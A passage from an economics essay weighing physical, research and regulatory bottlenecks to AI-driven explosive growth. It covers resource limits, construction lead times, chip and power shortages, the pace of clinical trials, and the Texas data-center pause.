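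At that rate, generating a hundred times today's useful energy would take solar panels on about a fifth of all habitable land, though many of them could go in deserts. An economy a hundred times larger would probably need less energy than that. According to the Energy Institute, world output grew 14-fold over the past 75 years while energy use grew only sixfold. If the same relationship held, the larger economy would use about 23 times as much energy as today's and need panels on 4 to 5 percent of habitable land. Real solar farms leave gaps between rows, which roughly doubles the area.

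Nuclear power also has a limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Generating a hundred times today's energy supply from nuclear reactors would release about 3.7 watts per square meter averaged over the globe, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add less heat, because panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

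Erdil and Besiroglu count 1.5 million square kilometers of built-up land out of 100 million that are habitable, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes Erdil as saying that most land isn't used. That is misleading, because farms and pasture take up nearly half of habitable land and forests more than a third. Location also matters, because empty land in Siberia doesn't add to the supply of land in central Tokyo.

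Known metal deposits would run out much sooner if mining grew 30 percent a year. The US Geological Survey puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, which would last 43 years at today's rate of mining but about nine at that growth rate. Iron reserves would last about ten years instead of more than 50, and doubling either reserve would add less than three years. Recycling would hardly help at that pace, because if metal goods last 20 years, the scrap from old ones would meet less than 1 percent of demand.

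However, reserves include only the ore that miners can extract profitably at today's prices. In 2000, the US Geological Survey put copper reserves at 340 million tonnes, and miners have dug up more than that since. Poorer ore takes more equipment per tonne. Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), models an economy of self-copying machines that doubles in about a year. It estimates that over the first several doublings, copper mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This adds only about a week to the model's shortest doubling time, because mining metal is a small part of what the economy does.

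Oil is a bigger problem. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times larger would use up most of the rest. Growth would still be fast without fossil fuels. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months in his fossil-fueled case to about a year and a half, and nuclear power would do slightly better.

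The mix of output would also change, so resource use need not grow in proportion to output. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), says the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" for GDP 30 times larger. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth would come from better quality and new goods. Erdil gives the example of a flight that gets no faster but becomes much more comfortable, though comfort has limits too.

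Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output has room to grow at least a hundredfold, enough for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less (strictly, closer to 17). They also estimate the risk of a new bottleneck from the historical record alone. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the first farmers, and in that time one bottleneck, population, has stopped the acceleration. This gives a 40 percent chance that a new one appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. An estimate from a single case is very weak, and they settle on a lower figure, between 10 and 33 percent.

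### Inputs that nobody can make more of

A scarce input can slow growth long before it runs out. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and every other input can be accumulated. If the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs is 1, land's share stays at 5 percent and growth slows only mildly. Capital initially growing 30 percent a year would still be growing about 24 percent a year after increasing a hundredfold, even with no new technology.

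If σ is below 1, land's share rises as other inputs become abundant. The ratio of land's income to the income of everything else changes in proportion to

(other inputs per unit of land)^((1−σ)/σ)

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold increase in machines per acre raises this ratio tenfold. The table starts from a 5 percent share.

| σ | Output with 10 times the other inputs | Land's share | Output with 100 times the other inputs | Land's share |
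|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 34% | 17 times | 84% |
| 1 | 8.9 times | 5% | 79 times | 5% |
| 2 | 9.3 times | 1.6% | 91 times | 0.5% |

In the top row, output can never rise more than 20-fold, which is about 11 years of growth at 30 percent. So an input's small share today is poor evidence that it won't matter later. Farmland's share of income fell for two centuries because people found ways to grow more food on each acre, so σ between land and other inputs, including better seeds and fertilizer, was in effect high. σ could be lower for building plots in city centers.

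Energy shows how σ depends on the time people have to adjust. When oil became scarce in the 1970s, American energy spending rose from about 8 percent of GDP in 1970 to more than 13 percent in 1981, because drivers and factories couldn't replace their cars and furnaces at once. As they replaced them, the share fell to about 6 percent by the late 1990s. Energy isn't permanently scarce, but its supply can be effectively fixed for a few years.

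### How fast physical output has grown

Output of individual products has often grown faster than 30 percent a year, but broad measures of physical output never have. The wartime figures below come from US official statistics, the Chinese figures from official statistics and the World Steel Association, and the 2025 figures from the Energy Institute.

| Output | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
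| US aircraft | 1940–1944 | 66% |
| US GDP | 1940–1943 | 18% |
| Chinese steel | 2000–2005 | 23% |
| Chinese cement | 2000–2010 | 12% |
| Chinese electricity | 2000–2010 | 12% |
| World solar power | 2025 | 30% |
| World electricity demand | 2025 | 3% |
| World energy supply | 2025 | 1.7% |

American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. But the country entered the war with idle workers and factories, and carmakers switched from cars to weapons in 1942. Even so, new plants took time. Ford broke ground on its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941 and reached its target of a bomber an hour only in 1944.

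China's steelmakers relied on imported iron ore, which rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2000 to nearly 620 million in 2010, much of it from Australia and Brazil. The world as a whole has no outside supplier, so a similar global expansion would require new mines to open at the same pace.

Solar power comes closest to a lasting precedent, though it supplied only 8.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Its growth also depends on its energy payback time, which is the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as its construction used. Binder uses this measure in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The payback time is about a year for today's large solar farms. A fleet of panels growing 30 percent a year would then use roughly a quarter of its output to make more panels, and even a fleet that used all its output this way would need about eight months to double.

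Binder thinks engineers could cut the payback time to around ten days, even with batteries and a thousand kilometers of power lines. His design uses extremely thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Their cells would be made from perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale in this form. Such a short life makes sense only while the fleet doubles every few months, because otherwise factories would spend most of their time replacing panels. Today's bottleneck is grids and storage, which are growing more slowly than solar generation, according to the Energy Institute's review.

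### How long big projects take

Binder says most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, companies often take two or three years to complete data centers that draw more than 300 megawatts. The other figures in the table come from the International Energy Agency for power lines, S&P Global for mines and the engineering company Exyte for chip plants.

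| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Factory | 1 to 2 years |
| Large data center | 2 to 3 years |
| Chip plant | about 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US |
| Nuclear power station | 5 to 6 years in China, 10 to 11 for the latest in the US |
| Long power line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| New mine, from discovery to production | 16 to 18 years |

Physical work explains only part of these delays. Exyte's comparison suggests that Americans could build chip plants in half the time, and mining companies spend most of the 16 to 18 years on exploration, studies, permits and finance. AI could shorten the studies and perhaps the exploration. Equipment deliveries are harder to speed up. A new gas-fired power station takes two or three years to build, but the buyer may wait several more for the turbine. The International Energy Agency found that buyers wait up to four years for a large transformer.

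If a country's stock of power stations, factories and other structures doubles every three years, it grows by 26 percent a year. In three years, builders have to add as much as the country had accumulated in its history, and also replace whatever wears out. From a starting stock of 100, they add 26 in the first year, 33 in the second and 41 in the third.

Suppose output doubles every three years and each construction project takes four. Every structure that opens during a doubling must then have been under construction at least a year before the doubling began. At any moment, the projects in progress have to equal about 150 percent of everything already in operation, compared with 13 percent at 3 percent annual growth. Projects just large enough for current demand would cover only 40 percent of demand when they opened, because demand would have grown 2.5-fold in the meantime. Explosive growth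 in physical output therefore can't begin until about four years after investors start building for it, and they have to build far more than their customers can use at the time.

Long lead times do not rule out fast growth once it is under way. In Binder's model, builders buy materials gradually, so a four-year project ties up the average dollar for only two years. A two-year lag on structures lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 17 months. This result depends on a planner who knows exactly what the economy will need and starts building it on time. Real investors would have to guess, and a wrong guess would leave them with half-finished plants or none. A forum user who shared Binder's interview with Fin Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is.

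### Whether robots could speed up construction

An economy growing as fast as possible would do a lot of building. Construction makes up about 5 percent of US output today and about 20 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Yet *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson 2023) found that value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled.

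Part of the decline could come from poor measurement, since statisticians struggle to tell a more expensive building from a better one. Goolsbee and Syverson checked this by counting homes built per worker, and that measure was flat or falling too. They also found that builders had become worse at turning materials into finished structures, and that states with more productive builders didn't gain a larger share of the work, the way better firms do in most industries.

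Robots could speed up building without reversing this decline, because investment could increase their number. They could also work around the clock, which would cut a two-year project to under six months if every step sped up equally. Binder expects robot crews to finish large structures in three to six months. But concrete would still need time to harden, and crews would still have to wait for manufacturers to deliver equipment such as transformers.

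AI could raise output before good robots exist by directing human workers, for instance through a headset. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar guess that this might double each worker's output, that better-run organizations might triple output, and that twice as many people might do manual work, for a combined increase of about tenfold. They are uncertain about all three numbers. The threefold gain from better management looks optimistic for construction, where good builders already exist and haven't displaced the others. Even the full tenfold increase would be a one-time rise in the level of output, not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

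### Shortages in the AI build-out

The companies building AI data centers are already competing for scarce inputs. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that prices of some goods important to data centers, such as memory chips, had surged as demand outstripped capacity. These increases, together with higher software prices, raised US inflation.

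Memory chips are the clearest case of AI demand raising prices. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported at the end of June that memory prices would probably rise another 40 to 50 percent in the next quarter. Madison365's *AI is making your life more expensive. Here's how* reported that Apple raised the prices of some of its most popular products by about 20 percent and blamed demand from data centers. AI chips need a kind of stacked memory that takes up about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so making it leaves less capacity for ordinary memory.

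A small industry can grow quickly for a while by outbidding other buyers. Suppose factories make 100 units of memory chips a year and data centers buy 30 of them. If data centers double their purchases every year while factories expand output by 20 percent, everyone else's supply falls from 70 units to 60 in the first year and to 24 in the second. In the third, doubling again would take 240 units, but factories would make only 173. From then on, data centers' purchases could grow only as fast as factory output. The stock of AI chips may have more than tripled each year partly because it started so small, which is a reason not to expect the whole economy to grow in the same way.

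Electricity is scarce in particular places. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and in 2023 data centers there used more than a quarter of the state's electricity, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The National Center for Energy Analytics expects annual US digital demand for electricity to grow by as much as 1,000 terawatt-hours by the early 2030s, close to a quarter of what the country now uses. It estimates that this will require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new capacity. But even running continuously, 100 gigawatts would produce only 876 terawatt-hours a year, so existing plants would also have to run more to meet the highest forecast demand.

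### What higher prices can and can't fix

Economists usually reply that shortages correct themselves, because high prices reward anyone who can produce more of the scarce good, use less of it or find a substitute. This is happening in energy and memory chips. The news site Axios reports that demand from data centers is creating customers who will pay a premium for advanced nuclear power and other technologies that were once too expensive. The three largest memory makers are earning record sums that they could spend on new plants.

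The reply works well over a decade but badly over a year or two, because until new plants open, a higher price mainly determines who gets the existing supply. The extra revenue goes to the current owners, and output hardly rises. According to a report cited in Fox Business' *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply*, the memory shortage could last for years. A delay like that is a nuisance at 3 percent growth, but if demand doubles every three years, supply that responds four years late stays far behind.

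Higher prices can also discourage the investment they are expected to attract. Semafor reported that shares in the seven largest US technology companies had fallen 10 percent, partly because of rising input costs. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests that the main constraint on using AI may shift from building capacity to paying for it. If customers won't pay enough to cover the high cost of chips and power, companies will build fewer data centers.

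Producers also have to believe that high prices will last, because a new plant takes many years to pay for itself. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 after expanding for a boom that ended. If producers doubt that AI demand will keep growing, it makes sense for them to expand slowly and benefit from the high prices. Long-term contracts can move some of this risk to buyers, but only if buyers are confident enough to sign them.

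Shortages can also follow one another along a supply chain. A data center needs a power line, the line needs transformers, and the transformers need copper and special steel. If each supplier waits for its own price to rise before expanding, the delays add up. Four suppliers that each need three years to expand would take 12 years in sequence, but could finish in three if they all started at once. Companies could shorten the delay by owning several links in the chain or sharing forecasts, and a government could do so by ordering everything together, as the United States did in 1942.

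The supply of land in a desirable location is fixed, so a higher price enriches the owner without adding any land. Builders can put up taller buildings, move elsewhere or do without, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so. Similarly, a power line can't be built without regulatory approval, however much customers would pay for it.

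## Clinical trials, field tests and other steps that take fixed time

High prices eventually bring more transformers and copper, but they do less to shorten the time research takes. Doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether a drug helps, plant breeders have to wait for crops to ripen, and engineers have to build a prototype before they can test it. AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for these results. Serial time is the time a process takes no matter how many workers or machines people add, because each step can start only after the previous one ends.

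A simple rule limits how much AI can speed up such work. If a share x of a process is serial and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (x + (1 − x)/k)

As k grows, this approaches 1/x but never exceeds it. This rule is called Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a fifth of a project is serial, the project can go at most five times as fast. Making the other four-fifths a hundred times faster makes the whole project 4.8 times as fast.

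### Ten years from first dose to approval

New drugs are the standard example. Phase I trials mainly test safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the evidence. The table gives averages for 2011 to 2020 from the American trade group BIO, and costs in 2013 dollars from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and two co-authors.

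| Stage | Average length | Drugs that pass | Cost per drug tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | |
| Whole process | 10.5 years | 7.9% | |

Because so many drugs fail, companies put almost 13 into Phase I for each one approved, which brings the cost of trials to about $1.2 billion per approved drug. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives a higher success rate than this implies, about 14 percent, based on records of more than 21,000 compounds.

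The process has not become faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time from first human trial to approval at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials and collects data on them, attributes this to slow recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials. Among drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, it found a median of 7.6 years for infectious diseases and 9.2 for immune disorders.

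How much AI could shorten the 10.5 years of drug development depends on how much of that time is fixed. Suppose following up patients takes four years, and AI reduces the time for recruitment, paperwork and review to nothing. Development would then be at most 2.6 times as fast. If follow-up takes only one year, the limit is 10.5 times. An AI that only designed drugs would help much less. If laboratory work before the trials takes another five years, doing it instantly would make the whole process about 1.5 times as fast.

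### Why a long wait need not mean fewer products

A long wait delays each drug but doesn't limit how many drugs arrive each year, because companies can run many trials at once. IQVIA (2026) counted 79 new drugs reaching patients worldwide in its latest annual review. At BIO's success rate, about 1,000 drugs must enter trials each year to produce 79. If companies started trials of 10,000 drugs a year instead, approvals would stay at 79 for about ten years and then rise to 790. The trials would cost around 1 percent of world output and need about ten times as many volunteers, who could be harder to find than the money.

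Waiting limits growth more when each project has to learn from the last. If a cure takes four rounds of trials, and each round lasts ten years and depends on the previous results, patients will wait 40 years no matter how many drugs researchers test in each round.

In his debate with Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu replied that researchers can often replace a sequence of experiments with a larger number run at once. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs together instead of launching one rocket a year and learning from each explosion. This saves time but takes more launches. Suppose a rocket has four parts, each with ten possible designs, and engineers can find the best design for each part only after settling the earlier parts. Testing one part at a time takes four rounds and 40 launches. Testing two parts at a time takes two rounds and 200 launches, and testing every combination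 at once takes one round and 10,000 launches.

So a rich society could probably halve the number of rounds, but removing them all would often be too expensive. Parallel tests also cover only designs that somebody has already thought of, while a failed test can suggest a new design. Besiroglu expects better-designed experiments and simulations to reduce the number of tests too. Clancy called these replies speculative, which is fair because nobody has tried research on that scale.

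Some waits that seem fixed can be shortened. Plant scientists have grown up to six generations of wheat a year in greenhouses, instead of the usual two or three, by lengthening the daily hours of light. Engineers age materials quickly by heating them. If a reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C, a common rule of thumb, testing a solar panel at 85°C instead of 25°C ages it 64 times as fast, so 25 years of wear takes about five months. But the heat test works only if heat causes the same damage as ordinary use, and breeders still have to test new varieties in fields over several seasons.

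If research in the feedback loop described earlier took a fixed time to produce results, output could not become infinite at a finite date, because technology at any time would depend only on research funded by past output. The growth rate could still rise without limit.

Long waits can also reduce the number of projects by making them less profitable. If investors can earn 30 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar of drug sales ten years from now is worth only 7 cents to them today. Explosive growth would probably bring returns that high, so it would draw money away from slow research toward work that pays off within months.

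### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of the development of "powerful AI". He uses that term for millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He expects it to design experiments and direct robots or human assistants as a biologist would, and says that people underestimate AI when they think of it as a tool for analyzing data.

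Amodei starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. He thinks talent limits the rate of such discoveries more than experiments do. The same few people often make several of them, frequently on small budgets, and scientists could have made some of them much earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.

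He believes most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once and raise their rate at least tenfold. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These two views are consistent if progress takes a few unavoidable rounds of experiments, with a very large number of experiments in each.

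Amodei assumes that a drug will take about one year from start to finish and will need only a few attempts. At that pace, researchers could complete ten successive rounds in a decade. At today's pace they could complete one, and the treatments arriving in the first decade would mostly be drugs that people had designed before powerful AI existed. Slow trials would therefore make his forecast for cures wrong, though his forecast for laboratory discoveries could still be right.

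He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. In a trial that compares two equal groups, the number of deaths, fractures or other events that researchers need to observe is roughly

31 / (ln h)²

where h is the event rate among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. Take 10,000 patients with a disease in which 2 percent of untreated people suffer an event each year. If a drug prevents a fifth of events, researchers need about 630 of them, which takes three and a half years. If it prevents half, they need about 65, which takes around five months.

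### The reply from trial specialists

Better drugs can therefore shorten some trials, but many delays have nothing to do with how well a drug works. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, responds to an interview in which Amodei again guessed that trials might take a year. She says he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Hospitals still have to recruit patients, ship drugs at the right temperature and satisfy regulators, and side effects still take time to appear.

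Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, in rats without ovaries, and 84 percent of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet good predictions haven't been enough to attract heavy investment, and only two drugs remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

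New osteoporosis drugs also have to beat the existing ones. This problem could spread to other diseases if AI produces good treatments, because each one makes the remaining events rarer and the next trial longer. In the example above, cutting the background rate from 2 to 1 percent would double the time needed to show that a drug prevents a fifth of events.

Teslo also argues that AI models need more human data to make reliable predictions, since developers now train them mostly on data from cells and animals. The human data come from small early trials, so slow trials would hold back AI-designed drugs too. She doesn't show how much human data the models would need, and better laboratory models of human tissue might replace some of it. But until AI can predict results in people much better than it does now, even a very capable system would have to learn from one trial before designing the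 next.

Slow trials also affect which diseases companies study. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found private investment was 112 percent higher in blood cancers than in solid tumors and attributed the gap to blood cancers' shorter trials. Each year cut from a drug's path to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 percent. If the effect compounded, cutting five years would raise investment by roughly 40 to 180 percent. Treatments for aging would benefit least from AI under current rules, because showing that a drug lengthens life takes decades.

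### How some trials became shorter

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in mid-March 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine nine months later. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was spreading so quickly that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccine prevented about 94 percent of cases.

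Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months. But volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of them to have two further months of safety monitoring. Those steps took about three months, so under those rules the process could have been at most three times as fast. A treatment for a disease that progresses over 20 years could not be approved even in nine months unless its trials had another way to measure success.

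Surrogate endpoints, such as bone density, are measures that predict outcomes like fractures or deaths, so researchers don't have to wait for the outcomes themselves. Regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumors. A bad surrogate can be dangerous. Doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths, until a 1989 trial found that more of the treated patients died. Validating a surrogate therefore takes long-term data on real outcomes, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than the science.

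Adaptive designs save time by letting researchers change a trial under rules set in advance, such as by dropping a failing treatment, adding a new one, or stopping early if the benefit is clear. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, hospitals tested several COVID-19 treatments against a shared control group. Less than 100 days after enrolling the first patient, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Each patient needed only 28 days of follow-up, so most of the saving came from faster setup and recruitment. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* also calls recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials.

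Regulators can speed up the start of a trial too. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and the sponsor just notifies the regulator. Industry contacts told Teslo that patients there receive the first doses in about half the time it takes in the United States.

These reforms are promising, but they haven't yet shortened development as a whole. According to the IQVIA Institute, trials have become longer overall and the gaps between them have grown by three months. Productivity nevertheless improved in 2025, mainly because late-stage trials did better, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

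### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Early results suggest that AI helps companies choose better drugs. In IQVIA's latest three-year window, 75 percent of AI-enabled drug programs at small biotechnology firms passed Phase I, a higher rate than for similar firms' other programs. A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found a Phase I success rate of 80 to 90 percent for drugs that AI had helped discover.

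However, Phase I mostly tests safety, and more drugs fail in Phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues found a Phase II success rate of about 40 percent, but from only ten drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Firms that use AI may also pick different diseases and targets than other firms do.

Individual drugs have done well. In 2025, Insilico Medicine reported a 12-week trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had suggested both the protein to target and the molecule. Among the 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations, succeeded in two Phase III trials later that year. Both drugs still went through human trials in the usual order.

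If AI raised the success rate to 75 percent in Phase I and 40 percent in Phase II, with everything else unchanged, about 16 percent of drugs entering trials would win approval, twice the present share. Each drug would still take just as long to test. The cost of trials per approved drug would fall only from $1.2 billion to about $0.9 billion, because Phase III makes up so much of it.

### How bottlenecks limit research

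Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modeled research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. He borrowed Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" for the extra progress that smarter machines bring. The model is similar to the one for the whole economy, with a research budget that managers can move toward whichever tasks are holding things up. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, progress per dollar rises by a factor of

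[q × (1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Here q is the fraction of human research tasks that people still do, s is the share of research spending that goes to equipment and other non-labor costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Jones sets s at one-third, based on American and OECD data. The table shows the maximum speed-up for two values of σ.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
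|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to take over a little more than half of human research tasks to achieve that, however intelligent it became. If it took over 80 percent, the machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made one step of drug design enormously faster without speeding up drug development very much.

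The value of 0.5 comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who found roughly that figure for the typical field of science and technology. They estimated it by comparing teams of people with different abilities, so it may not hold for machines.

Even the first row of the table is optimistic, because research equipment includes microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI does only half of the tasks that spending on equipment now covers, the speed-up at σ = 0.5 is 1.44 times. That would still raise productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, and after 150 years people would be about 50 times as rich as today instead of 15 times.

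Jones's model measures progress per dollar and does not account for serial time. It assumes managers can speed up any slow task by spending more on it. A drug company can speed up a trial this way by recruiting more patients, but it cannot make side effects appear sooner. The model therefore suits fields where many projects run in parallel, and overstates the possible speed-up where each experiment must wait for the previous one.

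### Which fields have to wait

Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics. The next table gives rough testing times and the number of rounds that fit into a decade if each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

| Field | What researchers wait for | Typical wait | Rounds in ten years |
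|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program to run | Minutes to days | Hundreds or more |
| Computer chips | A factory to make the prototype | 3 to 6 months | 20 to 40 |
| Crops | A season in the field | 6 to 12 months | 10 to 20 |
| Drugs | All phases of human trials | About 10 years | 1 |
| Particle physics | A new collider | About 15 years | Less than 1 |

National accounts don't divide TFP growth between fields of research, so any estimate of each field's contribution is crude. One way to estimate it is to assume that fields contribute in proportion to their research spending. According to the US National Science Foundation, the information industry, which includes software, did roughly a quarter of American business research in the early 2020s, and drug companies did roughly a sixth.

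If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and AI speeds up only software research, a quarter of the total, tenfold, TFP growth rises to about 3.3 percent. If AI speeds up all research except drugs tenfold, it rises to 8.5 percent. Slow clinical trials would therefore do little to prevent fast growth at first, especially since GDP misses much of the benefit of better medicine. Growth depends mostly on fields such as chips, machinery, vehicles and chemicals, which together account for more than half of research and where a test takes months.

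Both figures are probably too high over the long run. Jones points out that bottlenecks apply both among the tasks within each field and, through Baumol's cost disease, when the economy combines the results.

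## Regulation, licensing and political resistance

Clinical trials take years partly because of regulatory requirements, and governments could slow many other uses of AI by law. They could restrict AI development, reserve certain jobs for people, or refuse permission to build data centers, factories and power lines. Rules of each kind already exist, but none is strict enough to limit a whole economy to ordinary growth. The disagreement is over whether governments could make such rules much stricter and keep them that way for decades.

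### Limits on developing AI

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could ban very large training runs or make them more expensive, much as they have done with nuclear power. A run of more than about 10^27 arithmetic operations would be hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Courts could have a similar effect if they read copyright law as barring developers from training on books and articles without permission.

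Current rules fall well short of stopping AI development. A California law passed in 2025 makes developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit the size of a model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which slows Chinese developers and favors American ones. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

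### Jobs the law reserves for people

Legal requirements for human workers are far more common. About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. States generally let only licensed clinicians prescribe drugs and only lawyers represent other people in court. In 2023, the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI system coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Illinois has barred AI from conducting psychotherapy since 2025.

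European data protection law also limits what software can decide about workers. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them, such as a dismissal. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this right to Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud, and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

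A rule's effect on growth depends on how much human time it requires. If a manager has to spend ten minutes reviewing each dismissal, the rule barely limits output. But California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards. This fixes the labor needed per patient however good the machines become, just as the score of a horn quintet fixes the labor needed per performance in Baumol's example.

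The most heavily regulated sectors produce roughly 30 percent of US GDP. In the national accounts, government (including public schools) makes up about 11 percent, housing 10 percent, private health care and social assistance 8 percent, and private education 1 percent. Work that the law reserves for people makes up a smaller share. Hospitals, for example, have many unlicensed staff. Existing houses need little labor, so the housing rules that matter most are those that limit construction.

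Suppose, though, that tasks worth 30 percent of output did stay human and σ were 0.5. By the formula for bottleneck tasks, free machines for all other tasks could raise output about 11-fold, or 27 percent a year over ten years and 13 percent over twenty. That gain requires displaced workers to move into the remaining human jobs, which licensing makes difficult. If nobody could move, output would rise only 3.3-fold, or 13 percent a year over ten years and 6 percent over twenty. Licensing can therefore limit growth both by keeping tasks human and by restricting how many people may do them.

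### The pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of new data centers and told regulators not to connect any more to the grid until the audit ended. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had requested 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centers made about 90 percent of the requests. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more.

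Much of that demand was speculative. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, in September ERCOT put projects totaling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study. Abbott also halted environmental permits that month. Officials resumed issuing them on November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections.

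Developers had ways around the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region and that the order might not cover data centers that generate all their own power.

A longer stop is possible because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on data center construction until the legislature passes new rules. The legislative session ends in mid-2027. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reports that most US data centers due in 2027 are already under construction. But Texas accounts for 41 percent of the capacity expected in 2028, and a hold of more than six months would cause long delays there. Counting other states where Democrats won, nearly two-thirds of 2028 capacity could face delays, although most political analysts don't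 expect permanent bans.

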